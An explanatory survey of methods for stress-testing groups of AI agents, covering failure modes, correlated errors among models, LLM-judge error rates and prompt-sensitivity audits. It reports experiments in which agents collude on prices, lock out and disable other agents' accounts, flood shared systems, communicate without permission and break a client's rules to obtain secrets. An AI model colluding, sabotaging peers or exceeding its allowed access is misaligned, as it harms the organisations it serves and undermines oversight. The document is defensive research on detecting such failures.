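# Stress testing multi-agent AI systems for rare collective failures

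## Collective failures in groups of AI agents, and why ordinary tests miss them

Stress testing a multi-agent AI system means running the whole group of agents under many conditions, including unlikely ones, to find out when the group fails. Developers usually test agents one at a time, which misses failures that arise from interactions between agents, especially failures that need an unusual combination of conditions or occur in only a small share of runs. The methods for finding such failures come partly from AI safety research and partly from older fields that rely on simulation, such as reliability engineering and the modelling of markets and epidemics.

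### Basic terms

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) and software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to carry out actions. One example is a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund.

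A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. The refund agent becomes part of one when it must ask a second agent, which manages the company's cash, to approve each payment. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent security, defines these systems by interaction rather than by the number of models. Two copies of one model count as two agents if each can affect what the other does. A single agent that samples ten answers and averages them is not a multi-agent system.

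An agent-based model simulates individual agents, whose rules and interactions produce the behaviour of the whole system. In a simple traffic model, each car's only rule is to brake when the car ahead is close, and jams form even though no rule describes them. A simulated market or office populated by language-model agents is also an agent-based model, with a language model in place of a simple rule. Testers can therefore use methods developed for older agent-based models, although each run costs far more.

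A factor, or assumption of the test, is anything the tester must set before a simulation and could have set differently, such as the number of agents, the wording of the prompts, what the agents remember and who can message whom. A configuration gives every factor a value, such as eight agents, short prompts, no memory and open messaging. A run is one simulation, and replicates are runs of the same configuration that differ only by chance. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same eight agents may agree on a plan in one replicate and deadlock in the next.

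A collective failure is an unacceptable outcome of the whole system that may not appear when each agent is tested alone. For example, twenty refund agents could together empty a company's account even if each one respects a limit of $100 per payment and would pass a test of that limit.

### Safe agents, unsafe groups

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, using only two very simple agents. The sender transmits a number i and stops. The receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets one particular number, j, and otherwise stops at once. Alone, neither does anything dangerous on any input, because the sender never runs a program and the receiver never gets j. Together they are unsafe exactly when i = j.

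In this case, no list of approved agents can admit every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so admitting both pairs means approving all four agents. The list then also admits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is an unsafe pair.

The proof shows what is possible but not how real agents behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They gave 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Ten were consultancy briefs based on American enforcement cases, and two were software projects. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, an automated grader gave the organisations' consultancy proposals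 an average ethics score of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for the single agent's. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal scored a sample of 74 and found a similar gap, 0.38 against 0.72. Single agents refused the work more often, which earned them high ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

The transcripts suggest why. Managing agents split the work into narrow pieces, and agents given one piece, such as a financial projection, did not address the ethics of the whole task. When some agents objected, the others stopped emailing them.

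However, the gap varies by model and task, in ways a developer could not have determined from the single-agent scores. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a sepsis treatment task, but stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. Two GPT models mostly showed no gap, although one of them, GPT-4.1, scored low in both arrangements.

Yang and colleagues recommend testing whether interaction contributed to a failure by removing the link between the agents and running the system again. If the failure persists unchanged, it came from an individual agent. If it becomes rarer or milder, interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents created it. This comparison does not work for failures such as collusion, which cannot exist without a relation between agents. For those failures, the tester has to compare arrangements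 that all keep the relation.

Developers publish few multi-agent tests. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes current safety methods as "pointwise", meaning they govern how one model responds to one input. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found only two multi-agent evaluations: a simulated business contest and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI agents that should have worked separately communicated and collaborated without permission in July 2026.

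### Anthropic's experiments of August 2026

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains the most varied set of demonstrations so far. In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they set up background programs that queried the system 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Frequent requests are a sensible tactic for an agent that has the queue to itself, but they caused damage here because many agents made them at once.

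Agents running on the same model also made the same choices when nothing required them to. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward.

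Anthropic's pricing experiment used a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price alone. Economic theory predicts that the sellers will undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Three to eight agents took part, all with the same costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used the public list of offers to match prices to the penny.

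Another experiment split evidence among the four agents in each group. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse of two options, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the agents could weigh the evidence but failed to pool it.

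In the conflict experiment, three copies of one model were each told to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. The agents consistently came into conflict. They treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction, disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked the others out.

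### Six failure modes

In a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues sort collective failures into six modes. They focus on systems that a single organisation controls, so none of the six needs an attacker. The examples in the table are the institute's hypothetical cases.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes the premise of the next agent's work | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials and book lorries to match |
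| Inter-agent communication failure | A message changes meaning between sender and receiver | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent tells residents to use power normally |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same or similar models share blind spots | Five fraud detectors with one base model all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors until agreement passes for evidence | A panel adopts the first agent's advertising plan and ignores better channels |
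| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on a wrong picture of what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents meet their own targets at the organisation's expense | A stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid an approval limit |

Real cases can involve several failure modes at once. The flooded job queue combines mixed motives with monoculture, since each agent served its own jobs and all of them chose the same way to do it. Monoculture and conformity are easy to confuse because both end in agreement on a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues distinguish them by source, since conformity requires agents to influence one another, while a monoculture exists before they communicate. A tester can tell them apart by running the agents in isolation, where only a monoculture will still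 produce matching errors.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model have the same parameters and differ only in their prompts, what they have seen so far and the randomness in their word choice, so copies in similar situations tend to make similar mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between the errors of any two copies, written ρ, was about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions.

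A short formula converts this correlation into a number of independent agents. If N agents have errors of equal variance σ², the variance of their average error is (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Independent agents would achieve the same variance with a group of size

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten agents and ρ = 0.70, N_eff is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. Consistent with this, accuracy in the experiment stayed between 66% and 70% as the group grew from 5 agents to 40, and a single agent scored 70%.

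Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training step that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer raters prefer. In one open model, Tulu 3, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 with that step. Mixing different models lowered it to about 0.40. The models were small and the questions simple, so the exact values may not hold for frontier models.

Mixing different models does not remove the problem among stronger models either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of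 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which were built by three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions.

Part of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. Using a different model doesn't help with a case that every model finds hard, but the cause of the agreement matters much less to the size of the danger. Suppose each agent that reviews a piece of work misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it in 1% of cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.70, they would both miss it in 0.1² + 0.70 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 7.3%, of cases. Five independent reviewers would all miss the flaw once in 100,000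 cases. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model in which errors are correlated only because cases vary in difficulty, five reviewers with the same correlation would all miss it about once in 20 cases. A tester who multiplied the single-agent error rates would underestimate that risk by a factor of about 5,000.

### Two kinds of rarity

A collective failure is rare by configuration when few configurations allow it but it happens in most or all runs of those that do. It is rare by chance when many configurations allow it but it takes bad luck to occur in any given run. The sender and receiver in Franco and Gershenson's proof are a pure case of rarity by configuration. If each has 1,000 possible numbers, one pair in 1,000 matches. Only matched pairs fail, and they fail in every run.

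Let v be the share of configurations that allow the failure, which together make up the failure region, and let p be the probability that a run inside that region fails. For simplicity, take p to be the same throughout the region. A run of a randomly chosen configuration then fails with probability

P = v × p.

Two systems can have the same P of one in 1,000 with very different values of v and p. Suppose v is 0.001 and p is 1 in system A, while v is 1 and p is 0.001 in system B. If a tester picks one configuration at random and runs it 1,000 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure in system B is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. In system A it is 0.1%, because all 1,000 runs have the same outcome and only one configuration in 1,000 fails. If the tester runs 1,000 different configurations once each, the chance is about 63% in both systems.

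A tester who finds a failure this way has to run the failing configuration again to learn which kind it is. If it fails every time, the failure is rare by configuration. If the next hundred runs pass, the failure was mostly due to chance. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks trying to break a set of live agents, and they make a related point in *Agents of Chaos*. One counterexample proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the weakness causes harm.

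The share v also depends on how the tester weights the configurations. Conditions that make up a thousandth of the tester's range may be routine for some customers. Attackers also choose conditions deliberately, which is why Franco and Gershenson think safety measures based on the probability of an input are useless against malicious actors.

Most of the failures described above were common once researchers set up the right conditions. Collusion on prices began almost at once, and agents with contradictory orders consistently came into conflict. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which repeated each condition over multiple trials in 15 scenarios, also found frequent collusion and conformity. If such failures are rare in deployment, it is because the configurations that produce them are rare. Anthropic gives figures from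 single runs for the job queue and the branch names, so the frequency of those two failures is unknown.

There are fewer documented examples of failures that are rare by chance, but the conflict experiment contains one. If any ending other than a truce counts as a failure, Mythos 5 failed in about 2% of its episodes, which all had the same set-up. A tester who stopped after ten episodes would have had an 82% chance of seeing only truces. Experiments with a few dozen or a few hundred runs will rarely catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so the absence of such failures from the literature is weak evidence that they don't exist.

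To stress test for either kind of failure, the tester first defines the failure precisely and lists the factors to vary. The tester then looks for a measure of the group's state that shows when its behaviour changes qualitatively, varies the factors one at a time around a baseline, and varies them together to find combinations that cause failures. Sweeps and directed searches find configurations that fail, and rare-event methods estimate how often they fail. The final report should state how frequent a failure could be without the test detecting it.

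## Choosing the failure to look for and the assumptions to vary

Before a program can count failures, a tester has to turn a vague worry such as "the agents might collude" into a failure event, which is a yes-or-no question that the program can answer from the record of a run. The tester also has to set a time window in which the event must happen. A severity score is useful too, because nearly every run ends in "no" when the failure is rare, and the score separates the near misses from the runs that were never close to failing.

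### From a worry to a criterion

Take the pricing agents described earlier. Let m_t be the markup over cost in round t. The tester might define collusion as a markup of at least 20% in ten consecutive rounds, at some point in the first 100. One severity score that fits this definition is

S = max over t of min(m_t, ..., m_{t+9}) / 0.20, for t from 1 to 91.

The score S takes the lowest markup in each ten-round stretch and divides the highest of these values by the 20% limit, so the event occurs exactly when S reaches 1. Another score for the same event is the longest streak of rounds above 20%, divided by ten. The two scores can rank the same runs in opposite orders. A run with markups of 15% throughout scores 0.75 by markup and 0 by streak. A run with markups of 25% for nine rounds and 2% before and after scores 0.1 by markup and 0.9 by streak. The markup score gives earlier warning when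 prices creep up, and the streak score does so when agreements form suddenly and then break. Search methods use the score to decide which runs to pursue, so a poor choice of score sends them towards the wrong runs.

The time window affects the measured failure rate as much as the threshold does. A failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance in each round occurs in 0.1% of runs that last ten rounds and in 9.5% of runs that last 1,000. The window also limits what a tester can see. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had 24 agents meet in random pairs and pick a name from a list of ten. A convention counted as formed once 95% of the last 50 interactions matched, and a run stopped after 3,000. Six models met this rule at interaction 50, the earliest possible point. In the five whose full records survive, the agents had matched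 from the first interaction.

A tester who sets no threshold may measure a behaviour precisely and still be unable to say whether it counts as a failure. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network and measured how strongly agents kept to others who shared their opinion. The measure changed when they altered the set-up, but they had not fixed how high it must be to count as an echo chamber, so they had to report that the test for echo chambers was inconclusive. On their audit card, a form for reporting such tests, testers state the criterion before any results.

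### Thresholds, log rules and judges

There are three common ways to detect the event. A threshold on an outcome, such as the final price, takes little compute and is unambiguous, but high prices from any cause can trigger it, and it misses agreements that failed. A rule on the event log can look for the act itself, such as a message proposing a minimum price, but it finds only what its author foresaw. Anthropic's agents, for example, matched prices through the public list of offers once they had no way to talk, which a rule that checks messages would miss. A language model acting as judge can read the whole record and recognise behaviour that nobody listed in advance, but it also makes mistakes.

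Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, used all three on the same runs. Their agents worked alone, but the comparison also applies to groups. They wrote 30 hacking tasks in which an agent could obtain a secret code only by breaking the client's rules, and ran eight models on them 1,440 times in total. In 227 runs the agent submitted the code, which proves a violation. In another 46 the code appeared in the log but the agent didn't submit it, so a simple log rule would have caught those. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged all 46 and a further 285 in which the agent appeared to break the rules without finding the code. To catch those 285 with log rules, the researchers would have had to list every forbidden machine, alias and operation for every task.

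An expert who didn't know the judge's verdicts then checked 100 of the runs without a submitted code. The judge had flagged 50 of these and cleared the other 50. The expert agreed with 36 of the flags and found no violations in the cleared runs. So about 90 of the judge's 331 extra violations are probably false. The judge may also have missed up to about 50 violations among the 882 runs it cleared, because finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Part of the error comes from the definition of a violation, since five people who labelled a separate set of 100 runs all agreed on only 68.

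Caldwell and colleagues report the proven violations and the judge's estimates separately, which is good practice. They concede that their yes-or-no label is the same for one brief lapse as for a long series of irreversible acts, so a judge should also return a severity score.

Other judges miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and caught about a fifth of the defects. With that catch rate and no false flags, a reported defect rate of 10% means a true rate of about 50%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no correction can recover the true rate there.

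### How detector errors swamp rare failures

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 fails, and the detector catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good runs. A million runs then give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs that failed | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 runs that did not | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of 10,089 flags, 90 are real, which is fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if p is the true failure rate, r the share of failures the detector catches and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then the share of all runs that it flags is

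q = rp + f(1 − p).

When p is small, the second term dominates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where the team estimates how often users see forbidden content. If one view in 1,000 is a violation, a false-flag rate of one in 1,000 makes about half of all flags false. The team therefore tunes its detector mainly to avoid false flags.

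Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, p = (q − f)/(r − f). It works well for common failures, but for rare ones f must be known extremely precisely. In the example, q is 1.0089%. A tester who believes that f is 0.9% instead of 1% will calculate a failure rate of 0.12%, twelve times the true rate, and one who believes it is 1.1% will get a negative number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code that computes the correction and its confidence intervals, using human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates.

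*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same algebra to set a pass mark. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the highest acceptable flag rate is f + (r − f)α. When α is 1 in 10,000, the highest acceptable flag rate is 1.0089%, while a system that never fails would have a flag rate of 1%. A tester needs more than three million runs to tell those two rates apart, even if f is known exactly.

A better detector helps, but it is hard to prove that a detector is good enough. For half the flags in the example to be real, f, the share of good runs flagged by mistake, would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 good runs without a single false flag.

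Checking the flagged runs a second time is usually easier. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 81 real flags and 100 false ones. But if the second detector is a language model similar to the first, its mistakes will not be independent. With a correlation of 0.70, the figure from the earlier experiment on copies of one model, about 7,000 false flags would remain, and only 1.2% of the remaining flags would be real. The second check should therefore use a different method from the first, such as a rule applied to the logs or a human reader.

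How much a detector's errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants one genuine example of a failure should worry more about misses than false flags, since checking a false flag only takes the time to read a transcript. Someone who wants to estimate a rate should worry more about false flags. Both should check the detector under different configurations. Caldwell and colleagues warn that a judge's errors may depend on the type of task, the model it observes or the length of the record. If larger groups write longer transcripts and the judge flags long transcripts more readily, a tester will conclude that larger groups fail more often even if the true failure rate is the same.

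### The assumptions a tester can vary

After choosing a criterion, the tester lists what could be varied. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is a simulation framework that splits each agent into a model, a configuration that sets the agent's identity and instructions, a memory and a set of tools, so that a researcher can swap one part and keep the rest. A group adds further factors, such as its size and the network connecting its agents.

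Ye and colleagues divide changes into two kinds. A representation change presents the same information differently, for instance as a table instead of a sentence. A design change alters the system itself, for instance by changing which agents can communicate with each other.

| Factor | Examples of values to compare | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5; an older or newer release | Design |
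| Prompt wording | "knows about" or "is aware of" | Representation, if the meaning is the same |
| Persona format | A sentence, a bulleted list or a table | Representation |
| Group size | 8 or 50 agents | Design |
| Network | Who can message whom; who has the most connections | Design |
| Memory | The last two or four rounds; the same history as a table or as prose | Design for length, representation for format |
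| Timing | A 0.3 or 0.5 chance that each agent acts in a round | Design |
| Tools | With or without access to payments | Design |
| Initial state | An existing convention or none | Design |
| Share of faulty agents | 0 to 40% who never change their choice | Design |
| Environment | Payoffs, bandwidth, length of the news feed | Design |

Sensitivity to prompt formatting is a finding in its own right for a safety tester, although a social scientist would consider it a defect because a result about cooperation shouldn't depend on bullet points. Developers often reformat prompts, and if a new layout makes agents betray one another, the deployed system can fail that way.

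Defaults in the test software are the most dangerous assumptions to leave off such a list, because people rarely think of them as choices. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and an unreadable reply counted as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf noticed this only when reading the transcripts, and then gave each agent its own random order. With seven of the eight models, the agents still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Ye and colleagues' cooperation game counts a reply that stays unreadable after a retry as a betrayal, so a persona format that produced more garbled replies would appear to make agents less cooperative.

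### Setting ranges and handling factors that are not numbers

Real data are the natural starting point for a range. For their simulation of a technology forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) first measured ten separate 30-day periods of the real forum. The number of users varied from 385 to 721, with a mean of 576. But a range from ten observations is too narrow for a stress test. If the periods are comparable and independent, the next one has a 2 in 11 chance, or 18%, of falling outside it. The tester should extend the range to every value the system would still accept and record separately how likely each part of it is. The tester needs these probabilities to estimate how often failures occur, but not to search for them. When a quantity such as group size can differ by a factor of 100, the test values are best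 spaced by ratio (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on), because even spacing would put nearly all of them among the large values.

Some factors that seem to have no scale can still be varied by degree. Ye and colleagues varied how much like-minded agents connected with one another by rewiring their network to low, medium and high levels on a standard measure of this, while keeping each agent's number of connections the same. Comparing two hand-picked networks would have mixed the effects of these two properties.

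Prompt wordings have no such scale. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats them as random draws from a population of equivalent prompts, which must all keep the same task, content and answer format. The tester can then average the results across wordings and report the spread. The paper treats models and temperatures (settings for how random the word choice is) as fixed levels. Nobody deploys an average of two models, so the tester should report the results for each model separately.

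Averaging over prompts can hide a rare failure. If 5% of equivalent wordings trigger it, a test with five wordings has a 77% chance of including none that do, and a tester needs 59 wordings for a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers should therefore report the worst wording's result as well as the mean.

### Which assumptions have mattered in experiments

Ye and colleagues' main experiment is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition and models from four families. Each agent received a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, study its opponent for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in plain sentences, but 23.0% of the time when it was written as a bulleted list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3).

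The list also rephrased the persona slightly, but a third version put the same four phrases into a table with row labels, and cooperation returned to about 97%. The layout and labels must therefore account for the difference between the list and the table. Other changes had less effect on GPT-5.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk moved cooperation by at most 19.3 points, and changing the format of the agents' memory moved it by at most 6.2.

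The researchers also had each model play alone against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. The table shows the absolute change in cooperation, in percentage points, when each format replaced plain sentences. The figures for the programs are averages over the four.

| Model | List, against programs | List, two agents | Table, against programs | Table, two agents |
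|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

When two agents played each other instead of one playing a program, the list format's effect grew in three model families and shrank in DeepSeek. The table format's effect became much weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 alone would have concluded that the table was riskier than the list, but the reverse was true for the pair. It is therefore unsafe to screen factors on single agents and drop those that seem harmless. Some of the amplification may come from having two altered agents, because both players in a pair received the new format, while only one did against a program.

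In the social network simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost or reply for 15 rounds. When GPT-5.2 agents received their profiles as prose instead of bullets, they chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time (decisions with no target counted as disagreement). A test that logged only the type of action would have found almost no change. By the end, the agents' tendency to interact with others of the same opinion, measured on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.194 lower with prose profiles than with bullets. Among the design changes, a higher chance of acting in each round strengthened this tendency in all four models, while a longer news feed had little effect.

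Bin Tareaf's audit is broader but uses smaller models. It ran twelve open-weight models, each small enough for one consumer graphics card, through five games. The repeated games usually had 30 baseline runs and 10 runs for each change. Each contrast compares one changed setting with the baseline for one model in one game. Design changes significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 contrasts, and representation changes did so in 8 of 71. The choice of model mattered at least as much as either kind of change, since baseline cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across models. It was 7% for Qwen1.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-7B, successive releases from the same developer.

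*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also finds that design matters more than presentation, in this case for groups that generate ideas. The structure of interaction, such as whether a leader directed the group, explained 42% of the variation in how diverse the ideas were, about five times as much as the prompts did. The two shares come from different experiments, so the ratio is approximate. In Caldwell and colleagues' hacking tasks, stating the same rules casually or formally made no significant difference overall, although the effect ran in opposite directions for some models.

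Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, tested small changes in prompt wording in an epidemic model where 100 ChatGPT agents decide each day whether to stay at home. Changing the agents' names, or swapping "knows about" the virus for "is aware of" it, made no detectable difference. Saying that an agent "learns about" the virus lowered mobility by about 10 percentage points at the same level of infection. A sentence saying that the agent has enough savings but goes to work anyway raised mobility by about 9 points, although the researchers had expected savings to keep people at home.

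This is weak evidence about current systems. The runs appear to date from 2023, and there were only five per condition. The statistical analysis also treats each day as a separate observation, although days within a run are related, so the effects look more certain than they are. The null results are even weaker evidence because there were so few runs.

### Why two audits disagree about representation

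Ye and colleagues compared cooperation between two agents under different representations and found significant differences in 21 of 48 comparisons (44%). Bin Tareaf's figure is 11%. Very little of this gap comes from how the two classify game framing. Ye and colleagues count it as representation, while Bin Tareaf counts it as design because words like "exploit" add a moral judgement. Of Ye and colleagues' 36 comparisons that don't involve framing, 15 (42%) were significant.

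The statistical threshold explains more. Both audits correct for the number of comparisons, but Ye and colleagues do so within groups of three or six, while Bin Tareaf does so across all 182 contrasts. A contrast in the larger audit therefore needs a p-value of roughly 0.0003 to count as significant. Of Ye and colleagues' 36 results, 10 (28%) have a corrected p-value below 0.001, which is a similar standard.

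The models and personas probably explain much of the rest. Bin Tareaf tested small open models with a neutral baseline persona. Ye and colleagues used a persona that urged agents to exploit their opponents in a game where cooperation benefits both sides. Their agents therefore had strong reasons both to exploit and to cooperate, and a new layout could change which they favored. Bin Tareaf also had only ten runs per changed setting, and half of the models cooperated either always or never at baseline. These extreme baselines matter less than they seem to, because GPT-5.2 started at 98% cooperation and still fell by 75 percentage points.

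The audits show that representation effects can be very large when they occur. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, cooperation fell by 58 points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama 3.1. Phi-3 had formed conventions in 90% of runs, but it formed none when given a persona in table form. A tester with a small budget should therefore use most of it to vary the model and the design, but also test several representation changes on the whole group.

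## Describing collective behaviour: regimes and tipping points

Before measuring how much each factor matters, a tester should use a few dozen pilot runs to learn what kinds of behaviour, or regimes, the group has. Groups of agents often stay in one regime over a range of configurations and switch abruptly at a tipping point. Near that point, the same configuration can lead to either regime. Most sensitivity measures rest on averages, and an average over both regimes may describe a state that no run was ever in. The simplest measures also assume that a small change in a factor causes a small change in the outcome, which is false at a tipping point.

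### Choosing an order parameter

The tester first picks an order parameter, a single measure of the state of the whole group. When agents choose between two options, the usual one is the margin

m = (N_a − N_b)/N,

with N_a agents on one side, N_b on the other and N in the whole group. A group of 50 that splits 40 to 10 has m = 0.6, an even split gives 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. Unlike a severity score, an order parameter describes harmless states as well as harmful ones.

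The measure could be something other than a vote, such as the average markup for the pricing agents or the share of requests accepted for the flooded job queue. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), which simulates traffic with language models as drivers, uses average speed. Its traffic becomes unstable at about 50 to 60 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 80 to 90 for human drivers on a ring road.

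A group's average opinion also doesn't show whether its members are undecided or polarised. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 groups that discussed a two-sided question for eight rounds. They asked every agent for its vote five times per round and averaged the answers, so an agent's opinion could lie between −1 and 1. The group's average is 0 if half the agents waver at 0.2 and half at −0.2, but also if half are certain of one side and half of the other. The researchers therefore added a second measure, conviction, the average of the squared opinions. It is 0.04 for the wavering group and 1 for the polarised one. Most of their groups began undecided and built up conviction as they talked.

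### Plotting every run

The next step is to run one configuration many times and plot the final value of every run. Two separate peaks suggest two regimes. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) gives a clear example with 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents chose among 16 positions arranged in a line. A reward drew them towards position 12, where it was worth 8.4, and a control bonus of 6 drew them towards position 0, where the designer wanted them. In seven of eight runs, the average position ended between 10 and 14.6. In the eighth, it ended at 0.3, which is almost perfect compliance. The average across all eight runs was 10.6, which doesn't show that compliance was possible.

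When Qian set the bonus higher than the largest reward, every agent in every run went to position 0, so the population's response was close to a step function. In a follow-up that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no effect, while cutting the reward enough to cross the boundary moved all eight runs to position 0.

Eight runs can reveal that a second outcome exists, but they are too few to estimate its frequency well. One case in eight is compatible with any frequency from 0.3% to 53%. Pilot runs can also miss the second outcome entirely, since an outcome that occurs in a tenth of runs has a 12% chance of not appearing in twenty runs.

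The tester should also plot whole trajectories, because the final values may not show how a group failed. *Sensitivity analysis for agent-based models* (van Voorn, Ligtenberg and ten Broeke, 2014) describes a simple model in which agents harvest a resource that spreads across a grid. As the resource spread faster, the number of agents swung more widely, until the low point of a swing reached zero. The population died out in some of the ten replicates near this threshold and in all of them beyond it.

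Some systems have more than two possible outcomes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how often others had recommended each song, runaway cascades produced extreme and unpredictable favourites. The agents corrected these less well than people do. Averaging across runs hides such extremes, because a song that wins in one run and flops in the next will have an unremarkable average.

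Two peaks in the distribution of outcomes are evidence of two regimes only if they appear among repeated runs of a single configuration. If the tester has pooled runs with different prompts, each peak may come from a different prompt.

### Starting elsewhere and sweeping both ways

A regime that the group rarely enters on its own may still be stable once entered. To find such regimes, the tester has to start runs in unusual states, for example with most agents already on the wrong side.

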